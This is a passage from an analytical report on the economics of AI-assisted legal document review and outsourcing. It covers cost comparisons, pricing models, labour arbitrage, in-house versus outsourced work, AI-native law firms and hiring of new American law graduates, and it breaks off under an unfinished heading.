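Prices for both human and language-model review are hard to establish. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026) reports answers from 53 people, nearly all American, who gave their impressions of the market rather than invoices. For human review, the most common answer was $0.50 to $1.00 a document, though about a third didn't know. For language-model review, it was $0.26 to $0.50, and many others gave lower figures. For remote reviewers, 42% of respondents put the rate at $25 to $40 an hour, and another 36% put it higher.

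The table below prices the opioid review at $40 an hour for first-level reviewers and 30 cents a document for the machine, both taken from these ranges. The rates for second-level reviewers ($100 an hour) and for the lawyers who write the prompt and read the sample ($300 an hour) are assumptions. Second-level reviewers and the lawyers who read the sample each read 50 documents an hour.

| | Language model | 24-person team |
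|---|---|---|
| Setup, 18 hours | $5,400 | – |
| Machine fee | $13,500 | – |
| First reading, 1,123 hours | – | $44,920 |
| Checking sample, 1,000 documents | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Second-level review | $20,140 | $10,800 |
| Total | $45,040 | $61,720 |

The model saves 27%, or 49% if the client's software subscription already covers the machine fee. The table slightly understates the model's advantage, because the model found about 770 more responsive documents than the team. Each responsive document found costs about $16 with the model and $29 with the team. The table also leaves out project managers, who mostly cost $100 to $200 an hour in the survey and would have more work managing 24 reviewers than one lawyer.

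The saving depends heavily on who does the second-level review. The model sends second-level reviewers 4,670 more documents than the team does, and at about $280 an hour the extra reading cancels the saving. A law firm that gives the flagged documents to associates at $300 an hour would therefore spend slightly more with the model than with the team. The client can avoid this by having contract attorneys do the second-level review, or by checking only samples of the flagged documents. With no second-level review in either case, the model would save 51%, or 78% if there were also no machine fee.

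Sellers and users report roughly that range. Arnold & Porter put the saving in its privilege review at about 75% of the estimated cost of having contract attorneys read every document. It also relied on samples for much of the checking. The saving would presumably have been smaller compared with an older classifier, which also spares people much of the reading.

Arnold & Porter adds that the tool may not pay off for very large collections, because of the fee per document, or for very small ones, because of the preparation. In the figures above, the model becomes cheaper than the team at about 11,000 documents. Sexton's threshold is much lower. His team has used the tool on plenty of sets smaller than 10,000 documents, and his doubts about whether it saves time begin below about 1,000. Very large collections favour S-CAL, Cormack and Grossman's classifier, which costs almost nothing per extra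 document once people have labelled its sample. Cormack and Grossman could train and run it in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparing the text. Size alone doesn't favour human reading, which also gets more expensive with every document.

Keeling and colleagues expect smaller savings where the software can't read many of the files, or where a client insists that people read sensitive documents and its top executives' documents.

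### How free is the machine?

The fee for machine review has been falling quickly. In October 2025, Relativity announced that it would include its review and privilege tools in its standard pricing (Relativity, 2025). It now advertises them as included with a customer's data storage commitment, with no separate licence for AI. Benjamin Chi, a technology director at the law firm Finnegan, says the decision set off a prisoner's dilemma. Software companies would all earn more if they all charged extra for AI, but none wants to be the only one charging. Everlaw, a competitor, announced a similar change within weeks. Chi compares this to 2019, when American stockbrokers cut trading commissions to zero one after another.

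The included usage isn't quite unlimited, though. Relativity counts it in units, normally one for each document each time the tool returns a result. Errors use no units, but running a revised prompt on the whole collection uses as many as the first run. Customers who write their own questions use one unit for every five answers, so asking four questions about each of 100,000 documents takes 80,000 units. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how many units a subscription includes or what extra ones cost.

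Prices could also rise again. One respondent to ComplexDiscovery's survey thought that many sellers were rushing to win market share before they had worked out their pricing, and that computing costs might later force them to charge much more. In the same survey, 40% didn't know how their contracts treated documents that the software fails to process. Among the rest, the most common answer was that people review them at the normal rate, so these documents can be expensive to review even when the machine review is cheap.

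As long as there is a fee per document, showing the model fewer documents saves money. HaystackID's *Leveraging Hybrid Generative AI +Technology-Assisted Review Workflows to Reduce Review Populations* describes a project in which an older classifier ranked 748,612 documents, and the language model then read only 54,380 of them. At 30 cents each, that would cut the machine fee from about $225,000 to $16,000. If the fee falls to zero, this filtering service loses most of its value, and so does any markup a provider adds to the software company's price.

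### How much checking removes the saving?

In the Onit study of contract review, an outsourcer cost $36.85 per contract, the newer GPT-4 $0.25 and a senior lawyer $75.92. The model therefore saves $36.60 on each contract before anyone checks its work. If senior lawyers re-read a share of the contracts in full, the saving is gone when

share re-read = ($36.85 − $0.25) ÷ $75.92 = 48%

Whether the model saves a client money depends on how much more checking its work needs than the outsourcer's. If outsourced work needed no checking, the model would save money only if the client trusted it enough to leave about half of its contracts unchecked. If senior lawyers already re-read 20% of the outsourcer's contracts, they could re-read up to 68% of the model's before the saving disappeared.

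The junior lawyers in the study cost $74.26 per contract, so replacing them with the model would still save money if senior lawyers re-read up to 97% of the contracts it reviewed. An outsourcer's low price gives it some protection that expensive junior lawyers don't have, because each dollar spent checking the model's work takes a larger share of the saving when the work it replaces is cheap.

The 48% figure overstates that protection, because a check needn't be a full second reading. A senior lawyer who looks only at the clauses the model flagged might need ten minutes instead of the 43 that a full review took. Checking every contract this way would cost about $18 each, half the saving. She would catch most of the false alarms but miss the problems the model overlooked.

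### Who keeps the gain when hours fall?

The outsourcer's margin depends on how the client pays. Suppose it charges $40,000 to review 50,000 documents. Its reviewers need 1,000 hours and cost $25 an hour, so it earns $15,000 before overheads. Software then cuts the reviewers' work to 200 hours and costs 20 cents a document.

| | Revenue | Wages and machine fee | Left for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
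| Before | $40,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| After, at $40 an hour, with the client paying for the software | $8,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| After, at the old price of 80 cents a document | $40,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| After, once competition restores the old percentage margin | $24,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 |

With an hourly fee, the client keeps nearly all of the gain and the provider loses four fifths of its income from the job, so the provider has a good reason to adopt the software slowly. A fee per seat, where the client pays for a fixed number of reviewers each month, delays the loss until the client notices it needs fewer reviewers.

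A provider that charges per document keeps the savings from machine review at first. A provider that charges a fixed fee for a whole project does too, but it also bears the cost if the software does badly and people have to redo the work. Neither advantage lasts long when clients ask for new bids on every lawsuit, because competitors can buy the same software. A managed-service subscription protects the provider for longer, because the client pays a flat fee for a year or more of work such as contract review. But the client will ask for a lower price at renewal, and a well-advised client will have written future price cuts into the contract.

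Providers haven't settled on one way to charge for language-model review. In ComplexDiscovery's survey, 28% of respondents named a price per document as the main pricing model, and another 28% named a mix of models. Prices per gigabyte came next with 11%, and flat subscriptions had only 6%. One respondent described consultants who write the prompts and bill by the hour, with a minimum charge and a cap. This keeps hourly billing, but the provider sells far fewer hours at a higher rate.

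The law firm Morgan Lewis describes outsourcing prices that depend less on labour and more on the service's value to the client's business (*AI-Enabled Outsourcing*, 2026). Its *Outsourcing Trends for 2026* (2026) says that companies increasingly tie payment to results, such as satisfied customers or fewer support calls. This is still rare in language-model document review. Only 4% of ComplexDiscovery's respondents named payment by results as the main pricing model, and 79% had no experience of it. Document review results are harder to measure than call numbers, because recall depends heavily on which lawyer labels the sample. A provider paid for its recall would therefore want a say in choosing that lawyer.

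Some evidence suggests that sellers have kept much of the gain so far, though it concerns law firms, not outsourcers. Keeling and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 657 in-house legal professionals by the Association of Corporate Counsel. More than nine in ten named efficiency as the main benefit of generative AI, but legal departments weren't yet seeing lower costs from their outside lawyers.

### Why labour arbitrage shrinks

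The figures so far apply to any provider, but one that depends on low wages has a further problem. In a second invented example, a review costs $100 at home, $80 for labour and $20 for software, management and security. Abroad, labour costs a quarter as much and the other costs are the same. Software then does 90% of the reading and raises the other costs from $20 to $25.

| | At home, before | Abroad, before | At home, after | Abroad, after |
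|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $80 | $20 | $8 | $2 |
| Everything else | $20 | $20 | $25 | $25 |
| Total | $100 | $40 | $33 | $27 |

Moving a review abroad saves $60 before the change and $6 afterwards. If the outsourcer and the client split the saving equally, the outsourcer's margin falls from $30 to $3 per review, and it would need ten times as many reviews to earn the same amount. This happens even though the outsourcer adopts the software as quickly as everyone else and still does the work at the lowest cost.

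The saving from moving work abroad equals the cost of labour at home multiplied by the wage discount, here $80 × 75%. Cheaper software lowers the cost of review for everyone but doesn't increase this saving. The $6 saving may also be too small to justify sending confidential files abroad and supervising people in another time zone.

The account assumes that the remaining labour is as easy to move as the old labour was. Some of it may be easier, because a good prompt-writer in Noida can serve a client in New York as well as one in Chicago can, and moving a specialist's work saves more per hour than moving a first-level reviewer's. But there are few such hours. Specialists on JND's project worked only 17.5 hours. Even if their time cost $200 an hour at home and a quarter of that abroad, moving it would save $2,625. Moving the 3,940 hours of reading that the software replaced would save about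 $118,000, at a 75% discount on $40 an hour.

An outsourcer can still earn a margin in other ways. It may get a better price for the software than a client who runs two large reviews a year. It can reuse what it learned on earlier projects, so it may need fewer rounds to get a prompt right. It can also take responsibility for the result, which a client doesn't get from a software subscription. But none of these advantages requires low wages, so companies in expensive cities can compete for this business too.

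### What providers have done

Cimplifi is the clearest example of a review company that has changed how it charges. The day after Relativity's announcement in October 2025, Cimplifi (2025) introduced an all-in price per gigabyte for unlimited use of Relativity's review and privilege tools, for both single projects and subscriptions. The company presented this as a way to remove clients' uncertainty about fees per document. Under this pricing, Cimplifi earns nothing extra when a client reruns a prompt, and the price depends on the amount of data rather than the number of people reading it.

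Morae, another legal services company, used the software to avoid hiring. Relativity's *Morae Cuts Client Costs by 75% and Meets a One-Week Deadline* describes a review that would normally have required three or four contract attorneys and more time than the client had. Morae cut about 52,000 records to 20,000 with searches and filters, ran the language model on those, and passed the borderline documents to an older active-learning tool. One associate handled the project. Relativity published this account to advertise its own software. If the client's bill did fall by 75%, Morae earned 75% less from the job than it would have with the usual team, though the client might have gone elsewhere if Morae had missed the deadline.

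JND's project would have a similar effect on revenue. At $40 an hour, the 3,940 hours of first-level reading would have brought in about $158,000. The specialists' 17.5 hours at $200 an hour would bring in $3,500. A machine fee of 30 cents a document would add $59,000, but the software company would take a large part of that, and the price war is pushing the fee down. Sexton gives no prices, so JND may have earned more or less than this.

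The Indian outsourcing groups have the most to lose from shrinking labour arbitrage. Infosys BPM, the outsourcing arm of the Indian technology company Infosys, now sells its legal services mainly as a combination of software and process redesign. Its *redesigning the legal blueprint for an intelligent era* assigns simple, high-volume tasks to technology, and standardised work that still needs human judgment to "nearshore" partners in nearby or culturally similar countries. Surprisingly for an Indian outsourcer, the company recommends these partners as cheap "without the communication challenges of distant outsourcing".

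Infosys BPM also says that clients typically cut the time to complete a contract by 20% to 30% within three to six months. That is far less than the 99% savings in the Onit study, perhaps because contracts spend much of their time waiting for approvals and for the other side. The figure is more believable than the "zero-error legal compliance" the company promises in the same text. Infosys BPM gives no revenue, prices or staff numbers for its legal business, so its marketing may have changed more than its work has.

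Outsourcers can also use mergers to depend less on managed review, as Repario did when it bought UnitedLex. Whether this is profitable depends on how quickly software lowers the price of contract and patent work too. Private US companies generally don't have to publish their accounts, so outsiders often learn about their prices and deals but not their profits.

### Would cheaper review bring in more work?

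Some outsourcers hope that lower prices will lead clients to review more documents. This is plausible. Courts allow the producing side to consider cost, so cheaper review makes a broad request harder to refuse as too expensive. Companies might also review documents they now ignore, for example to look for problems before anyone sues.

In JND's project, the lawyers used searches and other limits to narrow 821,523 documents to 197,010 before the model read any. If reading were almost free, they could give the model every document it can process. The amount of reading in that one case would grow about fourfold, without any new lawsuits.

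The model would do most of that extra reading, though. In the opioid test, first-level reading, the checking sample and second-level review would take about 1,251 hours with the team and 239 with the model. Since setup and the sample take about the same time for any collection, the number of documents would have to grow about sixfold before human hours returned to their old level. That would take about eleven years if document volumes grew by 18% a year, as ALSP revenue did before 2023. If the client handed over the flagged documents without a second reading, even a huge increase in documents would add almost no human hours except for files the software couldn't read.

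The documents added by a wider search would also create less human work than the original ones. Lawyers filter out documents they expect to be mostly unresponsive, and by the cost formula, a set with lower richness produces fewer flagged documents if recall and precision stay the same. Precision often falls when responsive documents are rarer, so second-level readers would receive more false alarms. That would create some work but also make clients wonder whether the wider search was worth it.

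ComplexDiscovery describes rates for human review in early 2026 as relatively stable, so providers weren't yet cutting their hourly prices sharply. But its survey measured prices, not the number of hours clients bought. A provider could keep charging $40 an hour and still sell far fewer hours. Data on the same clients' review spending over several years would be a better test.

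## Will clients, law firms or outsourcers do the work?

Nobody has yet measured where the work of outsourced reviewers is going. In theory, AI could bring outsourcers more clients or fewer, depending on how far they cut their prices. American data show little sign that companies have hired more lawyers to do the work in-house, and some sign that work is moving from the most expensive law firms to cheaper ones. Predictions that outsourcers will get more work rest mostly on surveys of what lawyers expect.

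### When should a client do its own work?

In their November 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues set out a simple model of this decision. Suppose a company needs q contracts checked each year, and an outsourcer charges a price p for each. Checking them internally costs c per contract, plus a fixed amount F each year to keep up the capability, for example by updating the playbook and supervising the people who use it. Outsourcing costs qp a year, and doing the work internally costs F + qc. The company saves money by doing the work itself when

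q > F ÷ (p − c)

This assumes that the outsourcer charges more than c. If it doesn't, outsourcing is always cheaper. Here is an invented example:

| | F | c | p | Contracts a year above which in-house is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $120,000 | $40 | $100 | 2,000 |
| AI lowers only the client's costs | $60,000 | $20 | $100 | 750 |
| The outsourcer halves its price too | $60,000 | $20 | $50 | 2,000 |
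| The outsourcer cuts its price further | $60,000 | $20 | $40 | 3,000 |

A company with 1,500 contracts a year is below the initial threshold of 2,000, so it hires the outsourcer. If AI halves the company's own costs and the outsourcer's price stays the same, the threshold falls to 750 and the outsourcer loses the client. If the outsourcer then halves its price, the threshold returns to 2,000. At $40 a contract, the outsourcer would also win over some companies that used to check their own contracts.

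We therefore can't tell from the model whether LPO companies will have more clients or fewer, but we can see that keeping them can be expensive. After halving its price, the outsourcer keeps all its old clients, but this one pays $75,000 a year instead of $150,000. More work from the client wouldn't help much, because it would have to send 3,000 contracts to bring in $150,000 again, and at that volume it would save $30,000 by doing the work itself.

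Halving F may be too optimistic. Whale (2026), a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie who advises companies on outsourcing, points out in *Agentic AI and the future of outsourcing* that early business cases often leave out the cost of governance, maintenance, retraining and incident response. If F stayed at $120,000 in the third row, the threshold would be 4,000 contracts instead of 2,000. Whale adds that a client who brings work in-house also takes on the risk of errors, for which an outsourcer would be contractually liable. This is an advantage for outsourcers, though Whale expects some of them to resist liability for AI errors.

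The threshold applies to one category of recurring work, not to a whole legal department. Contracts arrive every week, but a company may have a lawsuit with a million documents only once in five years. It can't easily keep a review team, or even one practised prompt-writer, for work that rare. Most companies will therefore find first-level document review hard to bring in-house, even though it is easy to hand to a model, and an outside provider will probably still run it. Banks and drug makers that are constantly in court are an exception.

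### How a law firm can lose work and raise its prices

Zhang and colleagues' second result is that when cheaper providers improve, the most expensive law firms can lose work and still have a reason to charge more.

Suppose a firm's lawyers cost it $400 an hour, and it charges all its clients the same rate. It has 100 clients who each need one hour. Thirty have important cases and would pay up to $1,000, while the other seventy have routine work and would pay up to $700. At $700 the firm keeps everyone and makes a profit of $30,000. At $1,000 it keeps only thirty clients and makes $18,000, so it charges $700. Then a cheaper provider uses AI to improve its service and takes fifty of the routine clients. The firm would now make only $15,000 at $700, so it raises its rate to $1,000.

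This works only if the clients who leave care more about price than the ones who stay. It can also fail if the expensive firm uses AI itself, because lower costs give it a reason to charge less. But even if no client pays a higher rate, the firm's average rate rises when it loses the hours it bills at the lowest rates.

So rising prices at the top firms don't mean that cheaper providers are failing. But the firm's profit fell in the example, as it does in the model whenever a cheaper competitor improves and nothing else changes. If the most expensive firms are earning more than ever, something else must be raising their profits, such as growing demand for important cases.

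### What the American figures show

Using census data, Zhang and colleagues found that among lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working in-house rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, and was 29.0% in 2024. Most of this increase therefore happened before ChatGPT was released. The 2024 share is about three percentage points below the trend of the 2010s, but two points above the flatter trend from 2016 to 2022.

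They also checked whether industries that adopted AI faster had hired more in-house lawyers, and found no relationship. But the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 23% fewer in-house lawyers to 20% more in an industry with ten percentage points more AI use. The measure of AI use also covers the whole business, so it may have little to do with use in the legal department.

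Employment may be a poor measure of whether legal departments are taking work back from outsourcers, because a department with good software can do that without hiring more lawyers. The data also stop in 2024, before Anthropic and Microsoft released their legal tools in 2026.

The law-firm figures fit the second result better. Revenue at the 100 highest-grossing American firms rose 13% in 2025, while hours rose only 0.1% at the 50 of them for which Thomson Reuters had data. Their hourly rates rose about 9%. Midsize firms' hours grew roughly 5% in the second half of the year. Standard rates were above $1,000 an hour at the top firms and around $600 elsewhere, so a client could save a lot by moving routine work to a cheaper firm.

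But the revenue and the hours come from different samples. Flat hours and a 9% rise in rates would produce revenue growth of about 9%, not 13%. Revenue also includes fixed fees and foreign offices, which the hours leave out. Companies were also moving work to cheaper firms long before generative AI. By 2022, large firms' hours were already below their 2019 level in patent and tax work, where one model did relatively well on Harvey's benchmark. So Zhang and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shift.

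None of these figures measures LPO companies directly. American census data don't cover a reviewer in Noida. They also count as in-house any privately employed lawyer whose employer is outside the legal services industry, which would include a contract attorney on a staffing agency's payroll. Work that moves from a $1,000 lawyer to a $600 lawyer hasn't gone to an outsourcer. But the findings at least rest on public and industry data rather than on benchmarks made by micro1, which employs Zhang and colleagues.

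### Do surveys predict more work for outsourcers?

The forecast that AI will send more work to ALSPs relies heavily on one number. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Lawyer Survey Report* (2026) says that 51% of respondents expect work such as legal research, document automation and contract drafting to move increasingly to ALSPs. The company, which sells legal information and software, surveyed 810 lawyers in the United States, China and nine European countries in August 2025. It also gives figures for individual tasks:

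| Task expected to move to ALSPs | Legal departments | Law firms |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research and analysis | 53% | 49% |
| Document automation | 43% | 50% |
| Contract drafting and review | 40% | 44% |
| Intellectual property management | 41% | 34% |
| Discovery | 24% | 30% |

Wolters Kluwer breaks the 51% down into 53% of legal departments and 49% of law firms. These are exactly the figures for legal research, so the 51% seems to describe legal research alone. Only about a quarter of respondents expect the same for discovery, the category that includes litigation document review.

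The claim has become stronger as it has been repeated. Wolters Kluwer's *Reshaping the legal industry* (2026) states as fact that AI "is accelerating the outsourcing of routine work". An article in Conventus Law (2026) by the ALSP KorumLegal cites surveys in which more than half of legal professionals expect work to move to ALSPs, and lists document review first among the tasks affected. If the article means the Wolters Kluwer survey, the forecast had less support for document review than for any other task in that survey.

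KorumLegal's argument is reasonable, since AI mostly affects standardised, high-volume work and ALSPs have the most practice at organising it. But clients also went to ALSPs because the work needed many people, and AI reduces that need. ALSPs' experience is still worth something, but probably much less than the document reading they used to sell with it.

Lawyers also had expectations that are hard to reconcile with a boom in outsourcing. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 46% thought in-house teams would gain power and rely less on law firms, and 54% thought law firms would use their new efficiency to serve more clients or charge less. In autumn 2024, the Thomson Reuters Institute asked a more useful question, which separated the near future from the long run. A quarter of law firms and a fifth of legal departments expected their own use of AI to eventually reduce their need for ALSPs, but very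 few expected this soon. Many expected to use ALSPs more over the next three years.

What people say they have done is better evidence than what they expect. Roberts and Wilkins (2026), in *The scrambled competitive map*, an essay from Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession, cite a 2025 survey of legal departments by the consultancy Harbor. It found that 65% had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years. The table puts this next to the other two surveys:

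| Who might do more of the work | What respondents expected | What respondents said they had done |
|---|---|---|
| ALSPs | 16% of legal departments would spend more with independent ALSPs, and 3% would spend less | 44% had bought from one in the past year |
| Clients | 46% of lawyers thought in-house teams would rely less on law firms | 65% of legal departments had deliberately kept work in-house |
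| Law firms | 54% of lawyers thought firms would serve more clients or charge less | About a third of firms had an ALSP of their own |

Even the right-hand column doesn't measure the volume of work. A legal department that kept one type of contract in-house counts the same as one that fired its outsourcer. And if the work that legal departments kept would mostly have gone to law firms, outsourcers lost little.

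### Clients with their own software

The economist Luis Garicano, whose work Zhang and colleagues build on, argues that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and move work to their clients. New tools make that shift easier. In late January 2026, Anthropic released a legal plug-in that can review contracts, sort non-disclosure agreements and track compliance. In April, Microsoft added an agent to Word that checks clauses against a playbook and marks up the changes, according to Roberts and Wilkins. A company that already pays for Word can try the agent without a new supplier or a long negotiation, which lowers its fixed cost.

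The clearest evidence that people use AI to do their own legal work comes from individuals rather than companies. In 89 American federal court districts, the share of non-prisoner civil cases in which someone had no lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, then rose from 11.6% in fiscal year 2022 to 16.8% in 2025. Zhang and colleagues estimated a rise of 6.6 percentage points relative to petitions from prisoners in the same districts, who presumably have little access to chatbots, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier trend. The rise was largest in several kinds of case where people have to write their own complaint, which makes AI a plausible cause.

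Yet household spending on legal services, after inflation, was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025. Many of the people who represented themselves would probably never have hired a lawyer. Similarly, companies might use AI to check small contracts that nobody used to read. In that case, outsourcers wouldn't lose any work, but they would miss out on the growth they were hoping for.

So far, companies haven't stopped buying legal services either. In 2025, law firms' revenue from business customers was 5.5% above its earlier trend. Roberts and Wilkins say companies have long spent about 60% of their legal budgets on outside providers. But this may soon change, since the same Harbor survey found that the share of legal departments expecting to spend more on outside law firms fell from 58% to 37%.

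### Captive centres in India

A client can also employ lower-wage staff directly instead of using an outsourcer. Many large companies own offices in India and other lower-wage countries, known as captive centres or global capability centres, which do work for the rest of the company. Morgan Lewis reports that companies increasingly use them to keep control of staff and intellectual property while still saving money. Sometimes a client pays an outsourcer to build the centre, run it for a few years and then transfer it to the client.

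In the make-or-buy model, a captive centre has a high fixed cost and a low cost per contract. Suppose a centre in India costs $500,000 a year to run, plus $25 for each contract it checks, while an outsourcer charges $100 per contract. The centre pays for itself above about 6,700 contracts a year. If AI lowers the centre's cost per contract to $15 and the outsourcer's price to $50, the centre needs about 14,300. Cheaper review thus makes a new centre harder to justify for legal work alone, because the price of review falls by more than the cost of doing it, which also shrinks the outsourcer's margin.

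A company that already has a thousand accountants and engineers in Bangalore has paid for the building, security and management, so adding a ten-person legal team costs little more than the salaries. The threat to outsourcers therefore comes mainly from very large companies, which are also likely to be their best clients. The size of the threat is unclear because Morgan Lewis gives no figures for legal work. The firm also warns of drawbacks, including local employment law, tax rules and the risk of concentrating work in one place.

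### Can law firms take the work back?

Law firms gave up first-level review because their lawyers were too expensive to do it. With a language model, the first reading in the opioid test took only 18 hours of lawyers' time. A law firm can easily spare that, and it would not have to hire and supervise an outside team. In the make-or-buy model, a law firm also has an advantage over its clients, because a firm with fifty lawsuits under way can keep a prompt-writer busy all year, even if each client has a big case only once in five years.

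Some firms had begun to take the work back before language models were good enough to help. The Thomson Reuters Institute estimates that revenue at law firms' own ALSPs grew 80% between 2021 and 2023, from about $1.0 billion to $1.8 billion, while revenue at independent ALSPs grew 39%. Law firms' ALSPs still had only 6% of the market. At 52% of the firms that have one, clients don't deal with it directly, and 11% of these firms said they don't tell clients when they send it work.

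However, 62% of firms with their own ALSP also used independent ones, compared with 23% of other firms. The difference is partly because large firms are more likely to do both. Among the firms that used independent ALSPs, 40% planned to spend more on them and 1% planned to spend less. The firms gave these answers in 2024, when few could have run a review like the opioid test themselves.

Kirkland & Ellis is investing more in AI than any other law firm. According to Roberts and Wilkins, it is spending around $500 million over three to four years on AI that it will own, including more than $100 million in 2026. About 180 technologists are studying how 250 of its lawyers work. The spending comes to between 1% and 2% of Kirkland's $10 billion yearly revenue, and almost no other firm could spend as much for so small a share. But Kirkland makes its money from large deals and disputes, and it may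 not want to compete for cheap review work. Other firms are more likely to follow Freshfields, which has 5,700 users of Anthropic's legal tools, because it rents its software.

Cheaper law firms may have more reason to compete for this work. Zhang and colleagues matched 41 firms' finances with the ratings their junior lawyers gave them for using AI. Firms in the top-rated group earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the bottom-rated group. The link is weak and the ratings are opinions, but firms with more price-sensitive clients would plausibly try harder to cut costs.

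Roberts and Wilkins note that about 90% of the money clients pay law firms still comes from hourly billing, which gives firms little reason to save hours. This matters less for work that a firm used to send to an outsourcer, because the firm wasn't billing its own lawyers' hours for that work.

### Law firms built around AI

A new group of companies sells finished legal work, done by software and checked by lawyers. Julien Bek, an investor at Sequoia Capital quoted by Roberts and Wilkins, distinguishes them from ordinary software companies: "A copilot sells the tool. An autopilot sells the work." Outsourcers have always sold the work too, so the new companies compete with them more directly than software companies do.

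Of these firms, Crosby is the most like a contract outsourcer. Stanford CodeX's *Crosby*, an entry in an index of legal technology companies, describes software agents and lawyers who review, mark up and negotiate commercial contracts through email and Slack. The company was founded in 2024, has raised $86 million and earns money from subscriptions and services. In Stanford Law School's *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered*, its chief executive, Ryan Daniels, presents it as a law firm rather than a software business. Covenant has six lawyers and reviews investment-fund agreements for about 90% less than traditional law firms charge, according to Roberts and Wilkins. It may still cost more than an outsourcer.

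Norm Law serves large financial institutions. Its sister company, Norm Ai, sells compliance software to such institutions and asked them what they wanted from an outside law firm, its founder says in Law Gazette's *The way that AI-native law firms handle legal tasks and processes*. The asset manager Blackstone, also a customer, invested $50 million for the launch. In July 2026 Norm Ai raised another $120 million at a $1.2 billion valuation, according to The Fashion Law's *Legal Tech Funding and M&A Tracker*.

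These firms can also give legal advice, which LPO companies usually can't. Most American states allow only lawyers to own a law firm, but Arizona and Britain also allow outside owners. An outsourcer in India has to hand a difficult clause back to the client's lawyers, while a firm with an Arizona licence could check the contract, explain the risk and recommend a response.

Investors clearly believe in the idea, but their funding doesn't show that clients do. Norm Ai, Crosby and Manifest OS, which builds and runs law firms of this kind, have together raised just over $400 million, about 1.4% of what ALSPs earned in 2023. The Global Legal Post's *A fancy deck and a round of funding* reports that Norm Law declined to say how it would grow beyond its niche, and that Crosby didn't respond to a request for details.

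Eudia, a legal software company in California, has bought several ALSPs, and in September 2025 it opened its own law firm, Eudia Counsel, in Arizona. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model*, whose author sits on a Eudia advisory board, uses Eudia as an example of companies that build new law firms instead of buying old ones. Eudia's purchases of ALSPs complicate that argument, because the company evidently thought existing outsourcers were worth buying, perhaps for their clients, their trained staff or both. The software company Carta made a similar choice when it bought Avantia, a British law firm built around AI that already worked for more than 200 asset managers. An outsourcer's owners could profit from such a sale even if many of its reviewers later lose their jobs.

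### What the stock market was afraid of

Software companies could also take the money by selling tools that clients' own lawyers use to do the work. Investors reacted to this possibility on 3 February 2026, after Anthropic released its legal plug-in. Shares in Thomson Reuters fell 16%, those in RELX, the owner of LexisNexis, fell 14%, and those in Wolters Kluwer fell 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. Shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, fell nearly 20%, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. In a piece for Fortune (2026), Thomson Reuters put its loss in the initial sell-off at more than 30%, presumably over more than one day.

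Morningstar's analysts thought the market had overreacted. The plug-in helped in-house lawyers with contracts, briefings and standard replies, but not with legal research, which is the core of what Thomson Reuters and RELX sell to lawyers. RELX and Wolters Kluwer also earned only 10% to 13% of their operating profit from legal business. *Market Reaction or Overreaction* (2026), the first assessment by the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, called the consequences for electronic discovery unclear.

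Other evidence suggests that software companies are taking over part of what ALSPs used to offer. In 2022, access to technology was the second most common reason law firms gave for using an ALSP. It fell to sixth in the Thomson Reuters Institute's next survey, and the Institute suspects that some of that spending went to software companies instead. The wording of the question changed between the two surveys, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

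The share prices are weak evidence about legal outsourcing, because the companies whose shares fell mostly sell information and software. The plug-in's contract checks are much closer to an outsourcer's work than to a legal publisher's. But most legal outsourcers are private or a small part of a much larger group, so they have no share price of their own to show how worried investors are about them.

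## Has AI reduced jobs for junior lawyers, paralegals and contract reviewers?

Some contract reviewers have probably lost work to AI, but nobody seems to count these reviewers, so the size of the loss is unknown. New American law graduates still find jobs at close to a record rate. The largest law firms hired fewer of them in 2025, but the firms had chosen most of that class in 2023, when language models could do little legal work reliably. British job sites list far fewer paralegal vacancies than in 2023, but also far fewer other entry-level jobs.

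### New law graduates in America

The National Association for Law Placement (NALP) tracks the first jobs of American law graduates. Its report *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) shows that 92.8% of the class had a job in March 2026, the second-highest rate on record after the previous class's 93.4%. A record 84.6% had jobs that require a licence to practise law.

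Graduates found 7.7% fewer jobs than the year before, but the class was also 7.0% smaller. These students started law school in autumn 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so AI can't explain the size of the class. The table shows where the jobs disappeared, with some of the changes worked out from NALP's percentages:

| Employer | Jobs, Class of 2025 | Change from Class of 2024 | Change in % |
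|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | 19,869 | −941 | −4.5% |
| – firms of more than 500 lawyers | 6,588 | about −540 | −7.5% |
| Government | about 3,910 | about −670 | −14.6% |
| – federal government | 692 | −407 | −37.0% |
| Judicial clerkships | 3,253 | about −290 | −8.3% |
| Public interest | 2,945 | about −475 | −13.9% |
| Business | 2,180 | about −290 | −11.9% |
| Education | 445 | −39 | −8.1% |
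| All | 32,619 | −2,716 | −7.7% |

More than half of the lost jobs were in government, the courts and public interest work, where hiring fell for reasons unrelated to AI. The Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and agencies withdrew offers that students had already accepted. The federal programmes that recruit the best new lawyers took on 50 graduates instead of 317. Public interest groups lost federal funding and hired fewer people.

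The largest firms account for about a fifth of the loss. Their hiring fell for the first time since the Class of 2014, after growing by about 80% in between. The graduating class shrank almost as fast, so they hired about the same share of it, 18.2% compared with 18.3% the year before.

The decline doesn't appear in every count, either. The 200 American firms with the highest revenue hired 7,417 new graduates in 2024 and 7,426 in 2025, according to figures from the legal data company SurePoint in Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026). SurePoint and NALP count different firms, and mergers can move a firm from one of NALP's size groups to another. But SurePoint's figures also show that hiring was 1% lower in 2025 than in 2022, although the firms had grown a lot, so new graduates now make up a smaller share of their lawyers.

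Some large firms raised starting salaries for new associates from $225,000 to $235,000 in June 2026, which suggests that large firms still want junior lawyers, though they might want fewer and better ones.

### When the firms made their choice

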